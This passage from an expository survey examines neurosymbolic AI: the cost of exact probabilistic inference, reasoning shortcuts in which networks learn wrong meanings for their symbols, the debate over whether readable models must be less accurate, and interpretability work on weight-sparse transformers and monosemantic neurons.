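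Maene and colleagues tested KLay on a circuit of about 1.1 million nodes for finding routes on a 12-by-12 game map. One training pass through the circuit for 128 examples took 1.59 milliseconds. The usual gate-by-gate method took 18.9 seconds on the same graphics processor and 11.5 seconds on an ordinary processor. The neural network that read the map took 2.80 milliseconds, so the symbolic part was no longer the slower one. However, KLay doesn't make the original circuit easier to compile, so it can't help when a circuit is too large to build.

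### Search that can stop early

*DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) avoids building the whole circuit. Its program fixes one symbol at a time and checks whether the answer is already settled. For example, when checking whether a 9-by-9 grid of handwritten digits is a valid sudoku, the program may read two 5s in the first row. The grid is then invalid, so the program can skip every possible reading of the remaining cells.

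The answer is exact if the search runs to the end, and the program still has guaranteed bounds if it stops early. Suppose it has found readings with a total probability of 0.60 that give a certain answer, and others with a total of 0.25 that don't. The probability of that answer must lie between 0.60 and 0.75. The method is attractive for explainable systems because they can truthfully report this range in an explanation.

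Stopping early works best when the network is confident. If it assigns a probability of 0.99 to the most likely reading of each of 30 digits, the reading of the whole sum that combines them has a probability of $0.99^{30}$, or 0.74. Adding the 270 readings that differ from it in one digit brings the total to 0.96. A search that found these 271 readings first could ignore nearly all of the $10^{30}$ possible readings. At the start of training, though, the network assigns all readings about the same probability, so no small group holds most of the total.

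Valentin and colleagues compared their methods with A-NeSI, which trains a neural network to imitate the symbolic calculation. The table gives accuracy on sums of two numbers and average reasoning time per training example.

| Method | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits | 8 digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full search | 91.0%, 0.03 s | 87.4%, 0.48 s | 83.2%, 6.1 s | timed out |
| Search with a time limit | 91.2%, 0.006 s | 86.4%, 0.03 s | 82.7%, 0.27 s | 72.3%, 1.9 s |
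| A-NeSI, version with explanations | 89.5%, 0.02 s | 77.1%, 0.02 s | 65.8%, 0.03 s | 70.2%, 0.03 s |

The accuracy figures depend heavily on training. All the methods had more training on eight digits, and A-NeSI reached about 92% on four digits in the longer experiments in its original paper. The time-limited search's accuracy on eight digits also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. The running times are more informative than the accuracy figures. Full search took roughly 13 to 16 times as long for each extra digit, a much smaller increase than a hundredfold, but still exponential growth.

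Some useful tasks are small enough for exact methods. Valentin and colleagues also tested hybrids on identifying 11 plant species from a leaf's margin, shape and texture, which have only 120 possible combinations. Full search had the highest average accuracy on this task, 80.8%, and took about ten minutes in total, compared with about an hour for DeepProbLog.

### Sampling and imitation

Sampling draws readings at random according to the network's probabilities, applies the rule to each and counts the results. It works with any rule that a computer can run, but it gives only estimates and can miss rare outcomes. When an untrained network rates all digits equally, any particular sum of two 15-digit numbers has a probability of at most about $10^{-15}$, so the samples will almost never include the correct sum and the network has nothing to learn from. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic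 Learning* proves that estimating the training signal is intractable in general but becomes tractable during training. Results vary widely in practice. On the leaf task, one sampling method reached 79.6%, and another did no better than chance.

A-NeSI replaces weighted model counting with a neural network while the hybrid learns to read digits. To train this network, a program generates probabilities for the digits, draws digits from them, and adds the digits with the ordinary rule. The network learns to predict the sum from the probabilities. This needs no real images, so the program can produce unlimited examples. Van Krieken and colleagues reached 76.8% accuracy on sums of two 15-digit numbers this way. A reader with 99% accuracy per digit would do about as well, since it would read all 30 digits correctly 74% of the time.

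The 76.8% comes from a version that uses the imitating network only for training. To answer a question, this version takes the most likely digits and adds them with the explicit rule, so its explanation of the addition is still faithful. When van Krieken and colleagues let the imitating network produce the answer, accuracy fell to 61.8%, and the explicit rule no longer determined the result. The method also did worse on larger maps, finding the optimal route on 95% of 12-by-12 maps but only 17% of 30-by-30 ones. Adding sampling raised the 30-by-30 figure to 68%. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) also notes that engineers have to choose which probabilities to invent for training, and that the tests covered only a few kinds of problem.

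*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) presents a different approach, which guarantees that the output obeys the rules without computing exact probabilities. The method goes through the symbols in a fixed order. If the network's preferred value would break a rule, the method adjusts the probabilities so that the most likely permitted value is chosen. It produced valid paths on every 30-by-30 map, while exact methods timed out and approximate ones produced valid paths less than 7% of the time. It also handled sums of up to 1,024 digits. However, a valid answer can still be wrong. On sudoku puzzles, the method completed 66% of boards correctly. Because it chooses values one at a time, it may also miss a combination that is more likely overall.

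### Where hybrids spend their time

Digit sums and map routes are laboratory tasks, but *REASON* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured six larger hybrids on a machine with a workstation graphics card. The symbolic and probabilistic steps took 63.8% of the running time in AlphaGeometry, which proves geometry theorems, and 63.9% in Ctrl-G, which edits text under fixed constraints. The lowest share was 34.8%, in LINC, which translates questions into logic for a theorem prover. With a smaller language model, LINC's share rose to 65.5%, while its accuracy stayed about the same.

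Much of that time is wasted because logical steps access memory irregularly and branch unpredictably, which often leaves the chip's arithmetic units idle while they wait for data. In AlphaGeometry, the symbolic steps took 63.8% of the time but did only 19.3% of the arithmetic. Matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks, used 96.8% of the graphics processor's computing capacity, whereas logical operations used 14.7%.

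Wan and colleagues designed and simulated a co-processor for these steps, but did not build it. They report that it would run hybrids 50 times faster than a small processor for robots and 12 times faster than the workstation card. It would be only 1.6 times faster than the A100, a data-centre chip, but would use far less energy.

They describe the 12-fold and 50-fold gains as end-to-end, which is hard to reconcile with their other measurements. In their design, the neural work stays on the graphics processor, and on the workstation card it takes 36% of AlphaGeometry's running time. Even if the symbolic steps took no time, AlphaGeometry would run less than three times as fast. Faster hardware also does little to offset exponential growth. If each extra digit multiplies the work by 100, a 50-fold speed-up isn't enough to handle even one more digit in the same running time.

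Wan and colleagues also found hybrids consistently more accurate than plain language models of similar size on complex reasoning, mathematics and question answering, and sometimes as good as much larger ones. AlphaGeometry was more than twice as efficient as language models that write out their reasoning. But the researchers note that logical and probabilistic steps scale badly as tasks grow, which makes hybrids slower than plain language models. These results support using hybrids where computing power is limited. They are weaker evidence that hybrids can match the best opaque models, which are much larger and handle many more kinds of task than a geometry prover like AlphaGeometry.

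### Whether hard inference rules out large hybrids

Marra and colleagues list "Probabilistic circuits and NeSy cannot scale" among the misconceptions about neurosymbolic AI, or NeSy. They argue that the amount of computation also depends on the representation and the type of question, so a worst-case result about one operation can't show that every hybrid fails to scale. They add that some of the difficulty comes from the task itself. An opaque model has no fast exact method for an NP-hard scheduling problem either, and it can answer quickly because its answer doesn't have to be exact.

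Their best evidence for scaling comes from protein design. Exact training would require a sum over every possible sequence of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Researchers instead trained the model to predict each amino acid from the others, which only requires comparing the 20 or so candidates at one position. This let them train on samples with several thousand interacting amino acids. A separate solver still has to find a good complete sequence when the system is used, so part of the difficulty remains.

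This refutes the claim that hybrids can never scale, but it does not show that they can scale to everything the best opaque models do. In the digit, sudoku and map tasks, people already knew the rules and could state them in a few lines. Nobody knows whether the knowledge needed for medicine or law has enough structure to allow similar shortcuts, or whether people or programs could find that structure.

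A fast approximation may be good enough for training but not for use, when the system has to explain its answers. Marra and colleagues point out that certifying an answer can take much more computation than training. Some approximate methods keep only the few most probable lines of reasoning, so an explanation based on these can leave out others that would have changed the answer. Guaranteed bounds would reveal this, but they may remain too wide to be useful if the network's predictions are uncertain or search time is short.

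## Whether a hybrid's symbols mean what they say

A hybrid can reason exactly and still explain its answers falsely, because its network may have learned the wrong meanings for its symbols. In a simple example from Marra and colleagues, a hybrid is trained on images of handwritten digits in groups of three, given only the rule that the first digit plus the second equals the third. Its network can satisfy this rule by calling every image a 0, since 0 + 0 = 0.

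If the network reads all images of the same digit alike and the training data include every valid group, only two readings fit the data. Because 1 + 1 = 2, the network must read a 2 as twice its reading of a 1. Because 1 + 2 = 3, it must read a 3 as three times its reading of a 1, and so on up to nine times for a 9. No digit is greater than 9, so it must read a 1 as either 1 or 0. It therefore reads either every digit correctly or every digit as 0. A single image labelled as a 1 would settle which, but more examples of the same kind would not.

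Reading everything as 0 is a reasoning shortcut. A system that takes a shortcut still answers correctly on familiar data, but its explanations can all be false.

### A car that reads pedestrians as red lights

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) first analyzed reasoning shortcuts in detail in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. In one of their examples, a self-driving car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If engineers train its network only on the correct actions, the network can learn to report a red light when either is present, because both mean stop. If the engineers then reuse the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could fail to stop for a pedestrian because the network reports a red light instead.

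| On the road | Network reports | Car | Ambulance should | Ambulance does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | nothing | go | go | go |
| pedestrian | red light | stop | stop | go |
| red light | red light | stop | go | go |
| both | red light | stop | stop | go |

The car acts correctly in every row, so tests of its driving would not reveal the mistake. The ambulance drives on when pedestrians are in the road.

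The car's explanations are wrong too. When it stops for a pedestrian, it prints that the light is red. The explanation is faithful to the symbolic step, in which the "red light" symbol triggered the rule, but a reader will think the light was red. Formal checks can fail for the same reason. An engineer might prove that the car always stops when its "pedestrian" symbol is true, but this would not prove that it stops for real pedestrians.

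### Counting the shortcuts

Let $g$ be the true state of a scene, such as "pedestrian, no red light", and let $\beta(g)$ be the answer that the rules give for it. Let $\alpha$ be a mapping from each true state to the state that the network reports. The number of mappings that fit the training data is

$$\sum_{\alpha\in\mathcal{A}}\mathbf{1}\bigl\{\beta(\alpha(g))=\beta(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}\bigr\},$$

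where $\mathcal{A}$ contains all the mappings that the network could learn, and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. One of these mappings is the intended one, and all the others are shortcuts. The formula assumes that the input determines the true state and that the rules give exactly one answer for each state.

The car has four possible states, so there are $4^4=256$ mappings. The empty road is the only state in which the car should go, so the network has to map it correctly. It can map each of the other three states to any of those three, which gives $3\times3\times3=27$ mappings that produce the right answers. Of these, 26 are shortcuts, even if the training data include every state. In general, $M$ states with the same answer multiply the count by $M^M$, which is ten billion for ten states.

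More varied data can reduce the number when the training examples are incomplete. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), an overview of research on shortcuts, considers a hybrid trained on two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. The hybrid is given images of the digits and the correct sums, but no labels for the digits. There are ten ways to write 9 as the sum of two digits and six ways to write 5, so 60 readings of the images fit. Adding the example 5 + 5 = 10 fixes the reading of 5, and therefore of 4, which leaves six readings. Then adding 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct one.

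It also helps if the network has to read each image separately. A network that sees both images at once can swap the two digits without changing their sum. One that reads them separately has no shortcuts on ordinary digit addition if every pair occurs in training, because each digit added to itself gives a different sum. This is why the digit-adding hybrid described earlier has no shortcuts. But if the task is to say whether two bits differ, even a network that reads each image separately can read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 and still get every answer right.

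Even without shortcuts, nearly perfect answers only weakly guarantee correct symbols. The overview cites a theorem that bounds the error rate on symbols by roughly the $k$th root of the error rate on answers, where $k$ is the number of inputs the network reads separately. With two digits, a 1% error rate on sums guarantees only that the error rate on digits is at most about 10%, up to a constant factor.

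*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) includes a program that counts the fitting mappings before anyone trains a model. For the rule that three bits must all be 1, it finds six with complete training data, one for each way of ordering the bits. For the rule that the number of 1s must be odd, it finds 24, because flipping any two bits also leaves the answer unchanged. With a single training example, the all-1s rule has 48 fitting mappings if the example satisfies it and 336 if it doesn't, while the odd-number rule has 192.

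Counting shortcuts is model counting again, so the program can only estimate their number for larger tasks. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) gives a method for checking whether any shortcut exists without counting them all. The paper traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as when two symbols can swap places without breaking any rule.

### How often networks learn shortcuts

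The count shows which shortcuts are possible, but not whether training leads to them. In the 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues trained three types of hybrid to add two digits, with every pair of digits in the training data. For each type, they kept 30 runs that had learned the task almost perfectly. Of these runs, 83% to 100% had learned a shortcut when the network processed both images together, and none had when it processed them separately.

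Reading each digit separately was not enough when the training data left out some combinations. In another test, the data contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each with two even digits or two odd ones. A network can confuse even digits with odd ones and still get the sums right, because 4 + 8 and 5 + 7 both equal 12. The F1 score is 100 when a system finds everything it should and raises no false alarms. The three hybrids had F1 scores of 85.1, 99.3 and 98.1 for sums but only 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for digits. Random guessing would have scored about 10 for digits, so the networks had systematically learned the wrong meanings.

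Bortolotti and colleagues compared hybrids with other kinds of model on a similar digit task and on computer-generated traffic scenes. The other models included a concept bottleneck, which has to express its input in named concepts before it answers. It received labels for only some of these concepts. Another was built on CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions. The table gives average F1 scores out of 100.

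| System | Digit sums | Digits | Driving actions | Driving concepts | Actions under ambulance rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepProbLog (hybrid) | 94 | 6 | 80 | 49 | 62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks (hybrid) | 66 | 5 | 82 | 46 | 72 |
| Concept bottleneck | 89 | 44 | 60 | 61 | 45 |
| Plain neural network | 57 | 7 | 93 | 44 | 47 |
| Neural network using CLIP | 62 | 4 | 90 | 43 | 81 |

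Explicit rules did not improve the hybrids' concepts over those of the plain networks on either task, except by a few points on driving. When the rules changed, the hybrids' performance fell less than the plain network's, although the plain network's scores varied widely between runs. The network using CLIP lost the least and did best under the new rules, so good pretraining may protect against such changes at least as well as explicit rules do.

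Shortcuts also appear with real images. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on dashcam scenes with 21 concepts, such as red lights and obstacles. It scored 71.4 for actions but only 39.4 for concepts. Training it on concept labels as well raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2. A network trained only on the concept labels scored 60.3 for concepts, so difficult images and poor labels probably explain many of the remaining errors. Some of the labels needed for left turns were wrong.

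### How far the remedies help

Concept labels are the most direct remedy, but they don't always work alone. In the 2023 test with even and odd pairs, adding some digit labels left DeepProbLog's digit score at 0.1. The score rose to 88.0 when the researchers also rewarded the network for using all ten digits about equally often, and to 96.2 when they added a penalty for failing to reconstruct the images from the symbols. The same combination raised another hybrid's score only to 47.2. In the worst case, engineers would have to label every possible combination of concepts, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of concepts.

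Extra tasks can work very well. On a small dataset with three pairs of digits, DeepProbLog scored 0 for digits when it learned only sums and 37.6 when it learned only products. When it learned both, it scored 99.8, and the other two hybrids also scored above 98. But the extra task has to distinguish the symbols that the network might confuse. The 2025 overview incorrectly claims that adding products would remove every shortcut from its example with 4 + 5 and 3 + 2. Swapping 4 with 5, or 3 with 2, changes neither the sum nor the product.

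Remedies that need no labels tend to prevent some shortcuts but not others. Training a network to reconstruct its input image stops it from reading 3 and 5 as the same digit, because it then couldn't tell which one to draw, but the network can still swap the two. Engineers can also try to rename the symbols after training, which works if the network has only shuffled the names but not if it has merged two concepts into one.

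Changing the rules can help too. With a rule that red and green lights never appear together, a network that reads pedestrians as red lights will break the rule whenever a pedestrian appears with a green light. For addition, though, any new rule would change what addition means.

A form of labelling that needs fewer labels gives the network a few examples of each concept and makes it compare new images with them. Marconato and colleagues report in the overview that this can remove as many shortcuts as full labelling if the concepts form clearly separate clusters. But none of the four remedies with recorded results on the dashcam data, including full labelling, removed all shortcuts there.

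These results apply to hybrids whose rules people supply. A system that learns both its symbols and its rules can compensate for a wrong symbol with a wrong rule, and the number of shortcuts can be vastly larger. Concept labels help less here because a network can learn accurate concepts and still combine them by the wrong rule.

### Reporting uncertainty about symbols

If engineers can't remove a shortcut, the system could at least report its uncertainty. The car could give "a red light or a pedestrian" as its reason for stopping, with a probability of 0.5 for each. This explanation would be less informative but not misleading. In practice, hybrids usually assign very high probabilities to their symbols, even when they have learned those symbols wrongly.

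One cause is that many hybrids assume their symbols are independent given the network's input, and so multiply the symbols' probabilities, as the digit-adding hybrid does. With this simplification, exact reasoning takes less computation, but some hybrids are prevented from representing uncertainty correctly.

The task of saying whether two bits differ shows why. Suppose the input shows 1 and then 0. The network might have learned the correct reading or the flipped one, so it should give "1, 0" and "0, 1" a probability of 0.5 each. Both readings give the correct answer, that the bits differ. But if the symbols are independent and each bit has a probability of 0.5 of being 1, all four combinations get a probability of 0.25, including "1, 1" and "0, 0". The correct answer then gets a probability of only 0.5, when it should get 1. Training penalises this, so the network learns to commit to one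 reading, which may be the wrong one. The overview cites a 2025 proof that, for most methods of reasoning, the independence assumption prevents hybrids from representing their shortcuts by dividing probability between readings.

One way around the problem is to train several networks and encourage them to find different readings. If some classify a pedestrian as a red light and others do the reverse, their average is uncertain about those symbols but confident about green lights, which they all classify the same way. Five to ten networks were enough in experiments. A newer method uses a single diffusion model, which fills in the symbols step by step, so that later choices can depend on earlier ones. It estimated its own uncertainty as well as the group of networks did, or better. Either method can also show people which concepts to label first. Marra and colleagues note that independence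 is only a modelling choice, and several older types of hybrid never assumed it.

### Taking symbols from pretrained models

*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) proposes prompting a large pretrained model to list the symbols in an image or text, then using an ordinary program to reason over them. The model is not trained on the task, so it does not learn wrong meanings for the symbols just because they lead the program to the right answers.

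The researchers compared the two approaches on five tasks. The best trained hybrid was more accurate than the best prompted model at adding five handwritten digits (by 11 percentage points), handwritten arithmetic (by 25) and identifying plants from leaves (by 31). The best prompted model was more accurate at working out family relationships from text (by 39) and answering questions about scenes (by 15). The prompted models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are much weaker than the models of late 2026. The trained hybrids' lead generally narrowed as the prompted models got larger, so it has probably shrunk since.

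Prompted models also lost less accuracy when images were noisy. On handwritten arithmetic, a small amount of noise cut the trained hybrid's accuracy by 21 points and the prompted model's by 6. In one example without added noise, a digit that looked like a 1 was labelled 2. The trained hybrid classified it as a 2, perhaps because it had memorised the image.

Stein and colleagues checked the symbols on questions that the trained hybrid had answered correctly and the prompted one incorrectly. The trained hybrid's symbols were right for none of these family questions, 14% of the scene questions and 16% of the leaves. These figures cover only those questions, so they don't show how accurate either system's symbols are overall. People recruited online judged the symbols for the leaves. They rejected the trained hybrid's description of the leaf's edge in 59% of cases and its shape in 60%, but they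 agreed only weakly with one another, and hardly at all on texture.

The leaf task also shows how accurate symbols can lead to wrong answers. Its program identifies the plant from features such as a finely toothed edge, which may be impossible to see in the photograph. A model that describes only what is visible will often name the wrong plant, while a trained hybrid can learn to report whatever features lead to the right one. Improving the symbols would not fix this unless the rules or photographs also improved.

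Pretrained models make mistakes about symbols too. The 2025 overview predicts that they will separate simple concepts such as colour and shape, because matching images with captions requires it. But it cites studies from the same year in which such models failed to identify some basic visual concepts. Engineers still need to test the symbols against labelled examples, though testing usually takes far fewer labels than training.

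### Whether names make a model readable

The researcher John Wentworth had already argued that readable names can mislead people, in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022). He considers a small diagram in which the season affects rain and sprinkler use, and both affect whether the pavement is wet. The diagram looks easy to understand, but its mathematics would be the same if every variable were named with a random string. The same mathematics could also describe how room temperature and exercise affect sleep.

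Wentworth holds that interpreting a model means connecting its internal parts to things in the world, and that naming a part doesn't make that connection. Checking that a variable called "tree" tracks trees would be as hard as checking a neuron in a neural network. Unlabelled neurons might even be safer, because nobody would assume they knew what the neurons meant.

A reviewer of Wentworth's post thought its title was too strong because a model's size affects how easily people can understand it. A model that solves a problem with five unlabelled parameters is easier to understand than one that needs 5,000, but people can't understand either model if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion. The reviewer expected a probabilistic model with general intelligence to have billions of unlabelled parts, so this objection helps small symbolic systems more than large ones.

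Other critics pointed out that names often do have a reliable connection to the world. A program can look up the season in a calendar and get the sprinkler's state from a sensor on its valve. They also argued that a symbolic model's structure is informative in itself, since people can know how it combines its variables without knowing what the variables represent. Wentworth replied that variables in ordinary software also drift away from what they supposedly represent, which causes many bugs, but partly accepted the point about structure.

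The experiments support Wentworth's warning about names. In the even-and-odd tests, symbols named after digits almost never matched the digits in the images. The experiments give less support to the claim that checking a symbol is as hard as checking a neuron. Bortolotti and colleagues could compare a hybrid's "red light" symbol directly with labelled images. With a plain network, they first had to use another method to find where it might represent red lights, and that method added its own errors.

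## How much performance readable models give up

Even if its symbols are correct, a readable model may have to be less accurate than an opaque one. The usual reason, given in *Position* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2026), is that highly expressive models often do well by exploiting complex correlations across many inputs, and people find these correlations hard to interpret. A model that leaves them out will be easier to follow but may make more mistakes.

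The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called this trade-off a myth in her 2019 paper "Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable ...". Some documents contain both views. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) includes a chart of the trade-off and later tells regulators that interpretability and accuracy do not necessarily conflict. The disagreement has lasted partly because researchers have no agreed way to measure interpretability, and partly because the two sides tend to have different kinds of data in mind.

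### Why a simple model may do just as well

Rudin's argument is mainly about tabular data, in which every column has a meaning, such as a person's age or income. One of her examples is predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. Some US courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool whose workings are secret. On records from Broward County, Florida, a short list of rules was about as accurate:

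> Predict an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Anyone can apply these rules without a computer, and the rule that applies is a faithful explanation of the prediction.

Rudin's reason for expecting such models to exist is that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. If that set of good models is large, it probably includes a simple one. For a rough illustration, suppose that a fraction $\rho$ of all possible models is good enough and that $K$ of the possible models are simple. If the simple models were a random sample, the probability that at least one is good enough would be

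$$1-(1-\rho)^K.$$

If 100,000 simple models were a random sample of all models, the chance that at least one is good enough would be over 99.9% when one model in 10,000 is good enough, but only 1% when one in ten million is. Simple models are not a random sample, so this calculation only shows why the size of the set of good-enough models matters.

Noise makes the set larger. Suppose there is a true pattern in the data, but chance reverses a fraction $\eta$ of the outcomes. A model that matches the pattern in a fraction $a$ of cases then has a measured accuracy of

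$$a(1-\eta)+(1-a)\eta=\eta+(1-2\eta)\,a.$$

Noise therefore multiplies the differences in accuracy between models by $1-2\eta$. If chance reverses 30% of outcomes ($\eta = 0.3$), a model that matches the pattern perfectly scores 70% and one that matches it 95% of the time scores 68%, so a five-point gap shrinks to two. Arrests depend on many things that aren't in any database, and both COMPAS and the short list of rules are wrong about a third of the time.

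The argument is weaker where there is little noise, because a complex model can gain a lot from details that a simple one misses. Even when a simple model would perform well, it may be hard to find. Rudin acknowledges that building a good readable model can take a lot of computation and expert effort.

### Comparisons on tabular data

Experiments on tabular data mostly support Rudin. In *InterpretML* (2019), Microsoft researchers tested a readable model they had developed, which adds up separate scores for each input and for some pairs of inputs. People can plot each score as a curve to see, for example, how the predicted risk changes with age. The researchers compared the model with XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, on five datasets covering income, heart disease, breast cancer, lost customers and card fraud. They measured how often each model ranked a random positive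 case above a random negative one. The readable model was ahead of XGBoost or within about one percentage point of it on all five. Its biggest lead was about five points, on heart disease, but that dataset has only about 300 patients.

A readable model also needs inputs that people understand. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, developed a questionnaire to measure how understandable inputs are and validated it with 1,440 participants. If a bank's model rejects a loan because of a low "character" score, the applicant may learn very little from the explanation, even if it is faithful.

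In *Improving Explanations* (2026), the same group then tested whether choosing clearer inputs makes a model less accurate. They compared models that used the five most predictive inputs with models that used the five most understandable of the ten most predictive. They used one dataset about telephone customers who might change provider and another about whether patients smoked. They report that accuracy remained high with the clearer inputs. However, they didn't have users evaluate the explanations, and clear inputs don't make a model readable if it combines them in a complicated way.

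Standard tests may also exaggerate how well opaque models perform, because the test data usually come from the same source as the training data. Binkyte and colleagues simulated data on hospital readmissions in which some measurements predicted the outcome only because of how a particular hospital recorded them. A model that used only inputs with a legitimate causal role scored best on explainability. Another model, which used weaker causal knowledge and was trained on several hospitals, did better at a hospital outside its training data. These results come from a single simulated dataset whose causes the researchers specified themselves.

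### Images and text

Images are harder for readable models because a single pixel has no useful meaning. A concept bottleneck model instead identifies named concepts in the image and bases its answer on those. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues trained one to recognise 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. It identified about 80% of birds correctly, roughly two percentage points fewer than an ordinary network. Bottleneck models graded arthritis in knee X-rays about as well as ordinary ones. People could also correct a wrong concept, which improved the final answer.

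The loss of accuracy on birds was small only when the researchers trained both parts of the model together. Training them separately reduced accuracy to about 76%. But with joint training, the concept scores can carry information about the species beyond what their names describe, which makes the explanation less faithful. The loss of accuracy also varies widely between tasks. In the tests by Bortolotti and colleagues described earlier, a concept bottleneck beat a plain network on digit sums but did much worse on driving actions.

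With text, how much performance a readable model gives up depends on the task. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) reports that models with a concept layer were competitive with ordinary ones, and sometimes better, at classifying texts, a task with few possible answers, such as whether a review is positive. To generate text, the researchers added unlabelled units alongside the named concepts, so the named concepts only partly determined each word.

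### Language models with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make a language model readable without choosing its concepts in advance. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, with most weights fixed at zero. A zero weight means no connection, so each unit affects only a few others and people have fewer paths to trace.

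After every training step, a program kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. It kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer until it reached the target. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A separate limit allowed only about a quarter of the units to be active at a time.

The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. One task was to close quoted text with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they used a program to search for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still do the task well. The program removed a unit by fixing its value at its average over the training data. They measured readability by counting the connections in each circuit and taking the geometric mean over the 20 tasks.

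Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The circuits also did what the researchers said they did. A circuit could perform its task with the rest of the model deleted, and deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance.

The circuit for closing quotations has just nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head (a component that copies information between positions in the text) uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value. The network then predicts the matching mark.

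Understanding a circuit let the researchers predict mistakes. In another task, the model had to close either one list or two nested ones. Its circuit detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. The full model did fail on long nested lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the explanation is faithful, because it predicted behaviour the researchers had not used to derive it.

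Even these small circuits each took a researcher about a day of work. The units in the quotation circuit have 41 connections in total, nine of which matter for the task. The main units in the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and parts left out of the simplified account add another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace that circuit without already knowing which task to look for.

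### What sparsity costs

Removing more weights from a network of fixed size made its circuits smaller and its predictions worse. But when Gao and colleagues made a network larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights, both its predictions and its readability improved. A larger network has more places to put the same number of connections, and each unit has fewer of them.

So far, the researchers have found it difficult to extend this improvement beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping models readable. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. If an ordinary model took a month to train, an equally good sparse one would take about 8 to 83 years on the same hardware.

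Some of this inefficiency may be avoidable. Many units become permanently inactive during training, which better methods might prevent. But current chips are poorly suited to scattered connections, as they are to the logical circuits discussed earlier. Gao and colleagues believe that sparse models will probably never be as efficient as ordinary ones, and that training a readable frontier model this way is infeasible. They suggest building readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and using them to learn what to look for in stronger models.

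They also tried to explain an ordinary, already trained model by training a sparse model to match it, along with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal values. When they changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. These preliminary tests show that some units in the two models correspond, but not that the sparse model explains everything the ordinary one does.

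A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights instead of circuits. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, unlike the weights in ordinary models. The study also counts zeros as trivially interpretable. If 99.9% of a model's weights are zero, at least that share would count as interpretable, so the result for nonzero weights is the informative one.

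According to *Anthropic's SoLU Softmax Linear Unit*, a summary of work from 2022, an earlier design change that used a different function inside each neuron raised the share of neurons people could quickly interpret from 35% to 60% without reducing performance. The change may have made some other information in the network harder to find.

### Whether ordinary networks are already readable

None of this would be necessary if ordinary networks were already readable. For years, most researchers thought they were not, because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. A well-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023). The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained additional networks,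 called sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Many neurons that seem to mix concepts started with one concept and grew to cover neighbouring ones. For instance, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

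Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, an image model whose last layer had seemed almost unreadable, using newer design features but the same size and training data. After retraining, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. This is evidence against a fixed trade-off, because engineers had introduced those features to improve performance, and they also improved readability.

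The 90% figure is less certain. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and says the number depends on how much weak activity the auditor counts and on what qualifies as "one thing". For example, a neuron that responds to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether these count as one thing is partly a matter of judgement.

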